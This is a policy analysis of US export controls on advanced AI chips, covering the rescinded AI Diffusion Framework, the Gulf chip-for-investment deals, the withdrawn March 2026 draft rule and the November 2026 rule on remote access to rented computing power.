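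The counting method was also flawed, because chips that a company lost, damaged or resold no longer counted towards its country's cap. Unless BIS demanded proof, a buyer could have sent chips to China, reported them as broken and bought replacements.

Another exception let private companies outside the bottom group receive any number of chips to develop, make or store chips and servers, but not to train models. This protected the factories that assemble servers for the rest of the world. The companies had to record what they received and shipped, but they had to update the records only every six months, so chips could be missing for months before the records reflected it.

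Finally, the framework did nothing about chips that had already left the United States. Epoch AI estimates that most of the smuggling took place in 2025. Some of it involved new chips that the framework would have covered, but smugglers could also buy older chips second-hand.

The framework would probably have reduced both smuggling and large rentals in Southeast Asia. The size of the reduction is hard to estimate because it would have depended on how carefully BIS chose its validated end users. A single bad choice could have given an untrustworthy buyer 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, twice the ordinary country cap.

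### The argument over the tiers

BIS justified the framework as more than a way to stop smuggling. It argued that letting the most advanced models and largest clusters spread in stages would give the government time to understand the risks of each generation. It also argued that the framework would leave American developers room to expand abroad and give foreign companies access to chips in return for better security.

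Industry and allied governments protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Some of the tier assignments were hard to defend. Portugal belongs to both NATO and the European Union but had the same cap as Malaysia, while its neighbour Spain had none. The framework therefore set different American limits for countries within the European Union, where goods move freely.

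The caps also ignored population. Malta could import one H100 for about every 11 inhabitants, and India one for every 29,000. For chips used in training, BIS could reasonably defend this as a limit on cluster size, since 50,000 chips can train the same model in Malta as in India. That defense is weaker for the chips that hospitals, banks and shops need to run models every day, because that need grows with population.

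Middle-tier countries had little prospect of joining the top tier. BIS explained why it had chosen the 18 allies in that tier but described no procedure for adding others, and the most a government could negotiate was a doubled cap. Companies could gain more, since by 2027 a single validated end user could own more than six times as many chips as the ordinary cap allowed. But this benefit depended on the company's relationship with Washington, a dependence that might worry a government that wanted its own national AI industry.

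Gayed calls the framework central planning and says it drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. This is the objection that matters most for competition with China, because American companies don't supply or supervise data centres built with Huawei chips. Countries were unlikely to switch to Chinese chips in the short run, since China had few advanced chips to spare for export, but a switch is more plausible over ten years. A country that expects to run out of American chips in 2027 has a reason to start testing Chinese ones now, even if they are worse.

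The Trump administration objected that the requirements were "burdensome", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. BIS had expected only about 800 additional submissions, with each licence application taking roughly half an hour. That estimate leaves out most of the work, such as rebuilding a data centre's security or waiting for several departments to agree on a customer.

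The rule may also have been broader than necessary. The United States was worried mainly about China, and most countries in the middle tier had no known part in supplying it. BIS could have required licences only where it had evidence of diversion, but smugglers can move elsewhere, as Chinese buyers did when they turned to subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. A worldwide rule leaves them fewer places to go, but it also burdens many innocent buyers.

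### How it ended

BIS began counting licences towards the caps on 13 January 2025 and last updated its public tally on 10 February. Most companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the framework, and Under Secretary Kessler, who heads the bureau, told staff not to enforce the framework in the meantime, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

He promised "a bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note from another law firm, Jenner & Block, suggested that new restrictions might also give the United States leverage in trade negotiations.

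BIS published three guidance documents focused on China in the same week. As a result, companies now had to treat some remote access to computing power as a warning sign and either resolve the concern or get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News. In March, officials were also drafting a different system, with tiers based on order size.

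The framework formally remained law until its repeal. The law firm Pillsbury explained that companies had to decide for themselves how much legal risk to take. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release that dropped the framework was itself a rule that Congress could review.

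This uncertainty may have let chips reach Chinese companies. The framework had merged the older licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries with its new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the framework, some sellers could argue that neither requirement applied. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the May 2025 announcement created an opening for such sales, and nobody knows how many chips were sold this way in the following year.

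When BIS reaffirmed the older requirement on 31 May 2026, Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). They may be right in the strict legal sense, but a requirement doesn't stop many sales if sellers don't think it is in force. If Chinese subsidiaries did buy chips that year, the way the administration dropped the framework caused sales that the framework was meant to prevent.

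The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally rescinded the framework on 19 November 2026 as part of its new rule on rented computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This removed the country caps, the small-order exception and the control on model weights. According to Gayed, it also removed the red flag for American cloud companies that trained large models for foreign customers. Companies in countries such as Portugal and Switzerland can again buy the best chips without a licence. A Chinese developer that trains a closed model abroad no longer needs permission to send the weights home, although the new rule may stop it from renting the chips.

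### What survives

BIS kept the exception for companies that make or store chips and servers, one of two parts of the framework that Morrison Foerster identifies as surviving. The exception still helps factories in countries where the chips need a licence.

It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Before 2025, BIS's authority over chips made in Taiwan depended on their destination or the location of the buyer's headquarters. Now that authority covers such chips wherever they go, even where BIS requires no licence. This makes it easier to extend the licence requirement to more countries later, as BIS did in the same rule for five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion.

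## Chips in return for investment: the Gulf agreements and the March 2026 draft rule

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Framework, President Trump attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of a plan for the largest group of AI data centres outside the United States. The framework would have given the United Arab Emirates (UAE) a fixed allowance of chips. Instead, the UAE negotiated its own terms, which included investing in the United States. Saudi Arabia reached a chip agreement around the same time, and Qatar reached one in November 2026.

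The United States could bargain because exports of the best AI chips to all three countries had required a licence since 2023, and dropping the framework left that requirement in place.

### What each side promised

The planned UAE campus would have 5 gigawatts of data centres on a 10-square-mile site, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42, a state-run AI company in Abu Dhabi, is to build the campus and run it with American partners. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, expects 84 megawatts to power about 27,000 Nvidia chips. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would power about 1.6 million chips.

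According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to work on know-your-customer checks. They reserved the computing power for American hyperscalers and "approved cloud service providers". These published terms limit who may run the data centres but not who may rent from them. American rules at the time generally let hyperscalers rent computing power to Chinese customers, so the terms alone would not have kept Chinese developers out.

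The UAE also committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years and accepted security conditions that included removing Huawei equipment, according to *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) from Fudan University in Shanghai. Removing the equipment makes it harder for a Chinese supplier to reach a data centre's network through its own hardware or maintenance staff, and it ties the UAE to American suppliers. It does not stop anyone from shipping chips out of the country or renting them to a front company.

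Saudi Arabia also agreed to invest in the United States, and its government had to give Washington security assurances before it could buy advanced chips, according to Alper and Nellis of Reuters.

### The November 2025 approvals

The first large approvals came six months later, on 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to G42 and Humain. The limit was 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for each company, or 70,000 in total (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The Reuters report in Business Recorder, *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025), did not specify whether the limit applied to each company or to both together. The department set the limit as the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, so the exports could include other chips.

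If a GB300, like a B200, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, each company could buy about 87,500 H100-equivalents. That is nearly twice the three-year allowance the framework would have given the entire UAE. But the framework would also have let a validated end user install 100,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2025, so G42, if validated, could have had slightly more computing power under Biden's rules without pledging to invest.

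The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them, and BIS was still discussing them with the companies. The announcement coincided with the Saudi crown prince's visit to the United States, which suggests diplomacy influenced the timing. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a policy memo, describes the sales as part of a wider approach it calls "compute diplomacy" and as a precedent for later deals.

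### What has arrived

Progress has been slow compared with the announcements. In the UAE, a G42 subsidiary has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, and is preparing them for operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. At Humain's ratio of chips to power, the two buildings could hold about 64,000 chips. The chips approved for G42 would take up only a little over half of that capacity, and the rest would have to be filled with American companies' chips or chips from further approvals.

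After Iran named the campus as a target, the UAE began replacing the single site with a network of smaller, hardened ones, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. This helps protect the chips from missiles, but inspectors will have more sites to visit.

In Saudi Arabia, Humain was using chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, to serve customers by September 2026. It plans to add up to 250 megawatts with AMD and Cisco from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Humain's order of about 27,000 more Nvidia chips was due to start arriving only in the last quarter of 2026, and a newer generation was due to follow in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*.

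The investment pledges are harder to check. A ten-year pledge is not due in full until the mid-2030s, when the chips sold in 2025 will be obsolete.

### Qatar

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in the country. The terms cover physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS is to monitor compliance, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's new name for AI.

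The department linked the deal to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion that Trump had announced with Qatar in May 2025. The pledges work as a condition for entering the negotiations rather than as a price per chip. Divided across 300,000 chips, $1.2 trillion comes to $4 million each, while Datasection paid about $54,000 for each of its B200s in Osaka. The sum is also more than five times Qatar's annual economic output. It covers much more than chips, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of it Qatar would have spent anyway.

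The split is a better guide to security than the pledge. American operators will control two-thirds of Qatar's chips, and they have more to lose from breaking US export rules than a new state company does, though they still have to check who rents from them.

### The draft rule: conditions by order size

In early 2026 BIS tried to turn these one-off deals into a global system. On 26 February it sent a draft rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review. The rule would have set conditions based on the size of the order. Bloomberg reported on the draft on 5 March, and Alper and Nellis described its thresholds the same day.

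| Number of chips | Approximate H100-equivalents | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Under 2,500 | A licence, unless the seller monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that prevents clustering |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 2,500 to 250,000 | A licence and assurances from the buyer's government |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | 250,000 to 500,000 | The same, with possible visits by US export control officials |
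| 200,000 or more | 500,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, security guarantees, or both |

The H100 figures assume that the thresholds refer to GB300s, as the Fudan analysis reports. Accounts differ on the conditions for the top tier. Alper and Nellis wrote that officials were considering requiring investment or security guarantees. The Fudan analysis, which relies on press reports, describes both as compulsory. It calls the first "matching investment", meaning that a country that wants a giant data centre of its own must also invest in American ones.

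The size tiers make technical sense because larger clusters can train models much faster. By Heim and Egan's figures, 1,000 GB300s would need more than three years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, even if they worked as one cluster, while a cluster of 200,000 would need about six days. The software condition addressed a weakness of the AI Diffusion Framework, under which front companies could have combined many small orders. But such software works only while the buyer keeps it running, so a seller would also have to notice when chips stopped responding or were moved. Fudan University suggests that BIS might have required chips that can verify their own location, as bills introduced in Congress in May 2025 would.

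According to the Fudan analysis, a buyer in the middle band would probably have had to disclose what its data centre was for, who rented the computing power and even how the models were designed. BIS might then have sent officials to inspect the servers and their logs. The analysis objects that this would turn foreign data centres into American "enclaves" and force companies to choose between getting chips and keeping their customers' trust. That is a real drawback for an ally, but officials would have needed a list of renters to find Tencent behind Datasection or ByteDance behind Aolani Cloud.

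Unlike the framework, the draft made no exception for close allies. Nscale, a British company, has planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. The framework would have required it only to certify how it would use the chips, while the draft could have placed the project in the top tier if the chips counted as a single order. The draft would have kept the existing restrictions on blacklisted countries such as Russia, and it did not cover model weights.

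### Objections and withdrawal

Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought the rule could help reduce diversion and make the largest data centres more secure. But he objected that it required licences everywhere. He told Alper and Nellis that this raised concerns that the administration wanted the rule as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

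The administration's statements partly support him. The Commerce Department said it wanted to promote "secure exports of the American tech stack" and was discussing how to formalise the approach it had used in the Middle East, where buyers had agreed to invest. Trump sees chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). Officials did not publicly explain how investment would make the chips more secure.

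Investors reacted mildly. Axios' *Nvidia and AMD chips could be subject to U.S. approvals* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell on the news but ended the day up 0.2%, while AMD's closed down 1.3%. A licence requirement can speed up exports if officials approve applications quickly, or sharply reduce them if they don't.

The most important opposition to the draft came from inside the government. The 129-page document was BIS's sixth version and had left the Commerce Department, a step that requires the secretary's signature. Yet a senior White House official told Axios that it did not reflect Trump's position, another official called it a "very, very early set of ideas", and an industry source called it "diffusion 2.0".

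The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. An official told Freifeld of Reuters that it had only ever been a draft. A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine AI dominance with national security. The Gulf deals therefore remained individual bargains, and no published rule set out what other countries would have to offer.

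### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after the withdrawal, the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, invited companies to join the American AI Exports Program. Trump had created the program by executive order in July 2025. It selects American sellers and helps them find customers, whereas the withdrawn rule would have determined which foreign buyers could have chips.

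Companies apply as a consortium. A "pre-set" consortium has to offer every layer of an AI system: chips and data centres, data, models, security and applications. An "on-demand" consortium forms around one foreign deal and has to supply only what that deal needs. According to the Fudan analysis, on-demand consortia are likely to make room for smaller firms.

The department received 78 applications for full packages by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November it named the first 33 consortia, and applications for on-demand deals were to open on 30 November, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The program is now called the American SI Exports Program. American diplomats will offer the chosen packages to foreign governments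 from a "menu", and the sellers get faster licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

These results are only designations. Salesforce, for example, still has to find buyers for its package, which combines its own cloud system and AI agents with other companies' models. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could end up approving deals that companies would make anyway. The number of consortia doesn't show whether this is happening. A better test would be whether a country that was about to buy Huawei chips chose an American package because of the financing or the diplomacy.

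The government has also made American AI harder to sell abroad. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in a dispute over safety, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew it. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that removing the best models from all foreign users so abruptly showed that decision makers no longer cared about the program's strategy. A foreign government that buys a complete American system has to consider that Washington could switch off part of it. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy thought the episode might be a one-off, but that companies would still need a backup in case a layer of their system became unavailable.

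The program could reduce leakage if its packages keep chips abroad under the control of American cloud companies that check their customers, but it could increase leakage if faster licence reviews are less careful.

### Investment and leakage

The draft's investment condition, with its threshold of 200,000 chips, would not have applied to any of the deals that gave Chinese companies access to American chips. The largest rental with a published chip count, ByteDance's in Malaysia, was to have 36,000. Even Megaspeed's known imports over several years totalled 136,000 processors. Government assurances, licence reviews and site visits could have applied to these deals.

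Nvidia could not account for some of the chips at Megaspeed's sites, which also shows how much verification depends on visits. A Gulf data centre with 35,000 chips, mounted 72 to a rack as INF Tech's were, would have about 490 racks. Inspectors could count those in a day. Checking who uses the chips remotely is harder and requires the provider's records.

Investment might still help indirectly. A government with hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States has more to lose if its companies are caught helping China, and a small front company can't invest that much. But if G42 or Humain cheated, it would mainly lose its next shipment of chips, which BIS can withhold whether or not the UAE or Saudi Arabia has invested. A pledge adds to the deterrent only if the United States would put the investment at risk over a violation.

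An administration that has announced a trillion-dollar partnership might be reluctant to accuse its partner of diverting chips, because doing so would embarrass the administration and might lose it the money. There is no public evidence of such reluctance in the Gulf. But Trump defended the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed as a way to avoid upsetting China, so diplomatic interests have already slowed enforcement at least once.

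Demands for investment also compete with demands for security in the negotiations. A buyer will accept only so many conditions before it settles for fewer chips or looks for another supplier. If American negotiators use their leverage to get a larger investment, they have less left to obtain unannounced inspections or access to rental records. But a government that has already committed its money may accept inspections it would otherwise refuse. The Gulf agreements included both kinds of terms, so it isn't possible to tell from them which effect is stronger.

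The approvals for G42, Humain and Qatar cover 370,000 chips in total, or about 925,000 H100-equivalents if all of them are as powerful as a GB300. If 5% of that computing power reached Chinese users through diversion or disguised rentals, they would gain about 46,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. The chips have not been running long enough to establish a track record.

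On the evidence so far, the investment terms mostly make access more expensive, and any protection against leakage comes from the security terms. When BIS wrote a rule against Chinese use of foreign data centres in November 2026, it relied on licences and customer checks rather than investment. For an ally such as Britain, where the risk of diversion is low, a demand for matching investment would have been little more than a charge for buying American chips.

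## The November 2026 rule on rented computing power and five more countries

Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to rent large numbers of AI chips to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the rule that also rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework. The rule extends the licence requirement for chip shipments to cover Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

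BIS issued the rule three years after it first asked cloud companies, in October 2023, how it might regulate remote access. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department was facing criticism over its chip controls, and finishing the rule could help it answer its critics, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. BIS issued an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual consultation. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

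The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is unusual, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen it happen before. BIS now has to interpret and enforce the 132-page text.

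### What needs a licence

BIS still doesn't treat renting out computing power as an export. The rule regulates the chips instead. Under new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, send it on to another country or transfer it within a foreign country if it knows the chip will serve Chinese companies in a data centre on a "significant" scale. "Chinese" here is shorthand for any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country.

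The restriction depends on the customer's nationality, wherever the data centre is. It applies equally to a Japanese data centre in Osaka with a Chinese tenant, although Johnson describes it as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries.

Under export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided finding out. The rule also covers "indirect" access, so it still applies when a reseller stands between the data centre and the Chinese user. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters have to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them.

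Building the chips into a foreign product doesn't avoid the rule either. US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content. Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here, so a server assembled abroad falls under the rule if it contains a covered American chip.

BIS will decide each rental application on its merits, a looser standard than the one for buying chips. For example, BIS would by default refuse to let a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buy 1,000 H100s, but it would consider letting a Malaysian data centre rent the same chips to the subsidiary. The rule could be a near-total ban or a modest paperwork requirement, depending on how many licences BIS grants.

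### The threshold in chips

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips. An H100 scores 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

So at most 757 H100s fit under the limit, or about 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the limit is about 303 Blackwells, or slightly more than four racks like INF Tech's. At the rent Tencent pays in Osaka, 303 chips cost about $8 million a year.

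All the large rentals with published chip counts are far above the limit.

| Rental | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 5,800 | 8 |
| Tencent, Osaka | 12,500 | 16 |
| Tencent, Sydney (first 10,000 chips) | 25,000 | 33 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 90,000 | 119 |

Smaller rentals can fall below the threshold. The 256 B300s that Moonshot reportedly rented inside China come to about 640 H100-equivalents. Chinese companies are not allowed to have those chips in China, but a Thai data centre could rent them the same number without a licence under section 744.24.

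The limit is much lower than the one Heim and Egan suggested. They wanted special checks for customers approaching 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, which would take 48,000 H100s about 60 days. At the same speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years. BIS says it is also concerned about running advanced models, which can take far fewer chips than training them. A low limit also makes it harder to split a large project into small orders.

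The two limits also measure different things. Heim and Egan's limit counts the total work a customer does, so a provider has to track usage and estimate how efficiently the chips run. TPP is a rate, so the provider only has to know how many chips of each type the customer can use, which is easier to check and harder to dispute. But a rate doesn't account for how long the customer uses the chips. A customer that borrows 1,000 H100s for a weekend is over the limit, while one that keeps 750 for three years is under it, even though it gets several hundred times as much work out of them.

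It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", which could suggest a separate limit for each customer. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to a data centre's service to Chinese "companies", which suggests a single total. With separate limits, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of 50 unrelated Chinese companies, or 35,000 in all.

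### Linked data centres

A Chinese developer could also try to stay under the limit by renting 750 H100s at each of several sites. To prevent this, BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centres", which share resources and data over a network and operate as a unit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would count them together, and to consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate.

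To assemble 48,000 H100s without a licence, a developer would need 64 sites that BIS did not consider linked. The definition is clearest when one operator connects its own buildings. It is harder to apply when a customer rents from ten unrelated providers and combines the results with its own software. Tan thinks developers can spread frontier training across several data centres, but doing it across 64 small ones, over connections not designed for the purpose, would be much slower and more fragile.

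Running a finished model is easier to split up than training one, since each copy can work alone. With 20 small contracts at unlinked sites, a Chinese company could serve users from 15,000 H100s without triggering the requirement. The rule therefore restricts large training runs more tightly than everyday use.

### Chips already in place

Most chips that Chinese companies were renting in November 2026 had left the United States before the rule existed. BIS deals with them in two ways.

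The first applies when a data centre changes how it uses its chips. Suppose a Thai company buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and a year later rents 1,000 of them to Alibaba. Under the rule, that change of use is a transfer within Thailand, and whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A licence would probably also be needed if Alibaba bought one of the data centre's existing customers, because the customer's ultimate parent would then be Chinese.

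A data centre has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue rentals that were already running. Applying by then is not enough, so slow processing at BIS could end a contract that officials would have approved.

A data centre that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", so it may have trouble buying more American chips. That is a serious threat to a growing company such as Datasection, which was still waiting for equipment in Sydney. It would matter less to an owner that plans to run its present chips until they wear out and then close, because BIS can't switch off servers already running in a place like Jakarta.

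Shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect get a conditional 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster.

### The exception for recommendation systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the models that choose which video or product a customer sees next. BIS gives online shops and social media companies as examples and says these systems pose less of a threat to national security.

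The two largest known renters of American chips in Southeast Asia are in those businesses. ByteDance owns TikTok, and Alibaba runs online shops. Under the exception, they don't have to move an ordinary commercial service off American chips, and BIS doesn't have to handle a large number of applications about shopping recommendations.

It is also an obvious place to hide other work, because a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model. The traffic patterns Heim and Egan describe can help distinguish training from serving the public, but recommendation models need training too, so a provider that detects training still doesn't know what the model is for. It would have to inspect the customer's software or rely on a written assurance. Some customers use confidential computing, which prevents inspection.

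For example, ByteDance plans to use 36,000 chips in Malaysia. If it declared that it would use 35,700 of them for TikTok, the remaining 300 would be just below the threshold. Only ByteDance, and perhaps its landlord, could check whether the declaration was true.

### Licences for five more countries

The second main part of the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

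This requirement applies regardless of who the final user is. A Malaysian bank that wants chips for its own fraud checks needs a licence, even if it has no Chinese customers. The framework's exception for small orders is gone, so those probably need a licence too.

Companies based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if monthly reports are filed. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever ships or transfers the chips must file the reports. The exemption depends on the recipient's nationality, not the seller's. Aivres is Californian but Indosat is Indonesian, so Aivres's earlier sale of chips to Indosat would now need a licence.

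The exemption covers only the five-country requirement. If Oracle builds a data centre in Johor for its American customers, it can bring in the chips without a licence. But it needs a licence under section 744.24 to rent more than 12 million TPP there to ByteDance. An American company in Malaysia therefore has an advantage over its Malaysian competitors in getting chips, but not in renting them to Chinese customers.

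For everyone else, the licence requirement lets officials examine a buyer before the chips ship. Under this requirement, BIS could have asked about Megaspeed's ownership and customers from its first order. Unlike the framework, the rule sets no national cap, so Malaysia can have as many chips as BIS approves.

The rule also covers chipmaking. It removes some of the ways that chip designers in countries that need a licence can overcome BIS's presumption that their advanced chips are above the control threshold. Without this change, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia chips in Singapore might have set up a design firm there and ordered its own chips from Taiwan.

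BIS threatens penalties for countries that tolerate evasion as well as for the companies involved. The countries could face US import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a lower status in the export rules, and BIS could blacklist the companies. For a country that trades heavily with the United States, import restrictions could cost far more than its data centres earn from Chinese tenants.

### Data centres inside the United States

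Under this rule, a Chinese company can still rent 50,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence. The rule applies to exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within those countries. A data centre in Virginia buys its chips from an American supplier and keeps them in Virginia, so the rule doesn't cover them.

The rule stops there because BIS's old position was that cloud computing is not an export. BIS took a similar view of software on American servers. A foreigner could use a program remotely without an export taking place, as long as they could not download it or receive its code. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the new rule narrows this position but does not entirely overturn it.

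Chips in the United States are now the easiest for a Chinese company to rent, which looks odd. There is a reasonable case for treating them differently, because chips in Virginia are less likely to be diverted and easier to monitor than chips in Johor. But American cloud companies still have no general duty to identify their customers.

The surveillance may deter Chinese companies, and Congress could close the gap mid-contract. A developer that has just lost its chips in Malaysia might accept both risks.

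### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress would close the gap. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, arguing that controls on physical exports still let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled goods over the internet or through cloud services, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, without having to find that the chip was exported or transferred. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the bill would bring some remote use of chips inside the United States under export controls, and that applying it would require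 more customer checks.

The bill would give BIS the power to require licences, but no restriction would apply to a provider in Virginia until BIS wrote rules. Those rules could be as narrow as a limit on the largest training runs or as broad as a ban on all Chinese customers.

The bill still needs to pass the Senate and be signed by the President to become law. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons back the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In mid-November 2026, ten months after the House vote, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the bill had passed only the House.

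The November rule may have made the bill somewhat less urgent, since it covers the foreign rentals that had drawn the most attention. But the rule is less secure than a law, because BIS can change an interim rule after the comment period or stop enforcing it with a press release, as it did with the framework. A provider could also challenge BIS in court over whether renting to a new tenant counts as a "transfer" when the chips haven't moved. The bill would make that argument largely irrelevant.

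*AI Export Controls*, the American Action Forum think tank's analysis of an earlier version, predicted that such a law would hinder adversaries' military and AI projects but probably also limit AI development in the United States. Providers would lose customers and spend more on compliance. The added spending depends on the threshold. At 12 million TPP, most small foreign customers of an American cloud would be exempt, but the provider would still have to find out which larger ones had a Chinese parent company.

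### Were the earlier rentals already illegal?

BIS suggests in its explanation of the rule that some rentals to Chinese companies were already unlawful before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions "significant but contestable".

The best case for the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) view rests on the existing headquarters test. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) describes a licence requirement for exports "to" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. In the November rule, BIS describes the same requirement as covering chips exported "for" such companies. If "for" includes chips that someone else buys on a Chinese company's behalf, the requirement could cover INF Tech's deal in Jakarta. Aivres had lined up INF Tech before Indosat ordered anything, so the chips were arguably for INF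 Tech all along.

Several facts suggest otherwise, including BIS's own opinions on cloud computing. When BIS introduced the headquarters test in 2023, it separately asked the public how it might regulate remote access, which would have been strange if the test already did so. BIS also calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones. Wiley states flatly that until now the export rules did not bar data centres from providing such access. That seems the better reading for ordinary rentals, but it is less certain for a deal in which the Chinese customer chose the chips, paid in advance and took a claim on the equipment, as Alibaba's subsidiary may have done with Megaspeed.

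Because of this dispute, a data centre that wants to keep a Chinese tenant has to apply by February for a rental that BIS may already consider illegal. Some owners could decide it is safer to end the contract quietly, or to keep the tenant without applying. The May guidance offers them limited reassurance. It lets "bona fide operators" keep using their chips, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS neither defined the term nor said how long the permission would last. A promise not to punish past rentals that data centres disclose would help BIS get full and honest applications.

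### Finding the real customer

The rule gives Chinese companies a reason to hide their rentals. Some rentals that journalists once found in company filings will probably continue through front companies, so the public record may become less complete as the rule starts to have an effect.

A new Singapore company might ask to rent 5,000 B200s from a Malaysian data centre. When the data centre asks who owns it, the company names a Singaporean director and an investment fund in another country. If a Chinese parent is behind the fund, the rental needs a licence. The data centre may have clues, such as rent that comes from a bank in Hong Kong or engineers who fly in from Beijing to set up the cluster. If it ignores them, BIS can argue that it knew about the Chinese parent. But BIS has to hear of the case first, and the data centre has a reason to ignore the clues, because it has 5,000 chips to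 pay for and perhaps no other tenant.

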